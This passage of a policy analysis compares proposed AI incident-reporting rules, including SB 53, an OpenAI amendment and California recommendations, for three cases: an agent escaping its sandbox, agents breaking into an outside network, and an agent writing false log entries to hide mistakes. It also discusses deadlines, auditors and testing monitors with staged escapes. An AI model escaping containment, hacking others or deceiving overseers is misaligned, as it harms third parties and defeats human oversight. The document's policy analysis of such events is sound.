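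Some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters. An audit could reveal a weak sandbox before an agent exploits it. But the government would not learn from an audit about an escape that happened after the auditors left, so a federal audit law would still need a definition of a reportable incident alongside it.

### The same events under each proposal

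The table assumes that legislators turn each proposal into a reporting duty, except for OpenAI's disclosure framework, which is voluntary.

| Proposal | Escape | Break-in | Caught lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | No | No | Only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI's August amendment | Probably not: the agent bypassed only its developer's controls | Yes | No: no third party was involved |
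| OpenAI's disclosure framework | Probably, but OpenAI decides | Probably, but OpenAI decides | Probably, but OpenAI decides |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes, as a safety failure | Yes | Yes, as deception |
| California's November recommendations | Depends on the meaning of loss of control | Yes, if it resembles the Hugging Face attack | Unclear |

The break-in is the easy case because it has an outside victim. Even OpenAI's narrow amendment covers it, though only because it happened during a test.

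The escape is a harder case because the developer can say that its engineer contained it. But the agent used a real flaw in software that another developer may also have. It was also free to do harm for an hour, and it may have been luck that it only read web pages. Those are good reasons to report the escape even though nobody outside the company noticed anything.

There is a reasonable argument for excluding a model's lie from the definitions if it is caught. Monitoring worked, the engineer can reverse the change, and a government learns little from one false log entry. It would learn more from a hundred such entries in a month, particularly if there were ten the month before. A regular count of caught lies is therefore more useful to officials than a separate report on each.

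### How many reports

The number of reports would depend mainly on whether the law covers escapes or every false statement. If the 80 losses of control alleged in California's complaint had all happened in one year and each had required a report, Cal OES would have received fewer than two a week from OpenAI. A state could handle reports of escapes at that rate because it would have only a few frontier developers to supervise, even if some of the escapes proved trivial.

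Lies told during routine work could be far more common. If one in 10,000 interactions with a developer's internal coding agents contained a false statement that hid a mistake, ten million interactions would produce 1,000 reports. OpenAI's monitoring has already reviewed more than ten million interactions. An official reading that many reports might miss a serious one.

Arnold and Llerena would deal with this by reserving rapid reports for a few severe incidents. For many of the rest, companies could file periodic reports that combine events and leave out identifying details. For example, a developer might report the break-in separately but list the lie in a quarterly table.

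Sorting events this way brings back some of the vagueness that a broad definition avoids, because a developer must decide which tier an event belongs to. But a mistake would do less harm. Under SB 53, a developer may never report an event that falls just short of the definition. Under a tiered law, the developer would still report it, though late and in less detail, and officials could then ask for more information.

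### What a developer can know in 48 hours

A 48-hour deadline would be shorter than New York's 72 hours and the five days that the EU Code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. Its effect in July would have depended on which event started the 48-hour period, as with SB 1047's 72-hour deadline.

OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents controlled an internal server. If it had been required to report this within 48 hours, somebody at the company would have had to write an account of what had happened by 7 July, the day it resumed its hacking tests.

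A short deadline also limits which conditions a definition can reasonably include. Within two days, an engineer can usually establish that an agent connected to an address outside its sandbox, or that a log entry does not match the command that ran. She is unlikely to know whether the agent meant to deceive anyone or how much the event raised the risk of a catastrophe. If California keeps such conditions and cuts the deadline to 48 hours, developers could argue that the period has not begun because they are still investigating.

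The bare first notice that Arnold and Llerena suggest might state only what happened, which model was involved and whether the danger continues. The later account could answer the questions they list about the July attack, including:

- how hard the sandbox was to escape;
- what instructions and incentives the agents had;
- how the model's safeguards differed from those on public products;
- how long detection and containment took;
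- whether earlier incidents should have warned the developer;
- how soon the developer told the people affected;
- what would change before testing resumed.

They think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could be reported on more relaxed timelines than the November recommendations propose. That may be right for the full account, but it is less convincing for the first notice, because when an agent breaks into somebody else's network, the victim may still have stolen passwords to replace. A fast notice to Cal OES would help that victim only if the law also required the developer or the state to warn them.

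### Readers, secrecy and reasons not to look

The people who receive the reports have to understand them. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the information stays in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. In their Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information by urgency among the early choices that will affect for years how California manages AI risks. Staff with the right knowledge are scarce, and developers also want to hire them. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

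Outside auditors could do some of the investigating, but most depend on developers for access or income. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters. The November report recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to developers, so that a developer could not choose the firm that examines its failures.

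A report on an escape may describe a software flaw that nobody has fixed. Publishing the report at once would help attackers, but keeping it secret would leave other users of the same software exposed. Arnold and Llerena therefore want strong confidentiality for companies' proprietary information, but they also want the government to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. They note that outside experts, including employees of competing developers, quickly asked useful questions about the Hugging Face attack once it was public.

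They also object that some state laws restrict who may see developers' assessments of the risks from internal use, even though the federal government would usually take the lead on a threat to national security. Foreign regulators may also hold relevant information. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so an American agency could in principle obtain information from a report filed in Brussels.

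A broad definition can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. If a company must report every escape, and perhaps face a subpoena as a result, it can reduce its legal exposure by searching fewer logs or running fewer difficult tests. A harm threshold creates less of this problem because victims and journalists may notice a serious injury even if the developer doesn't look for it. They are much less likely to notice an agent that escaped for an hour.

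Arnold and Llerena's proposed minimum requirements for risk assessment would limit this. Anonymising and combining reports would also reduce the disadvantage to the company that looked hardest for risks. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument from METR and others that regular reporting reduces the pressure to rush assessments just before a release.

OpenAI's August amendment is more useful here than as a definition. A legal duty to monitor models in training and evaluation would stop a developer from claiming that it had not discovered a break-in because it never looked. The duty would have to cover internal use and the developer's own controls, or the monitoring would miss the kind of behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in October. It would also need a quality standard, since a company could otherwise comply with a monitoring program that seldom flags anything. An auditor could test the program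 by planting a few staged escapes and false log entries and checking how many it caught.
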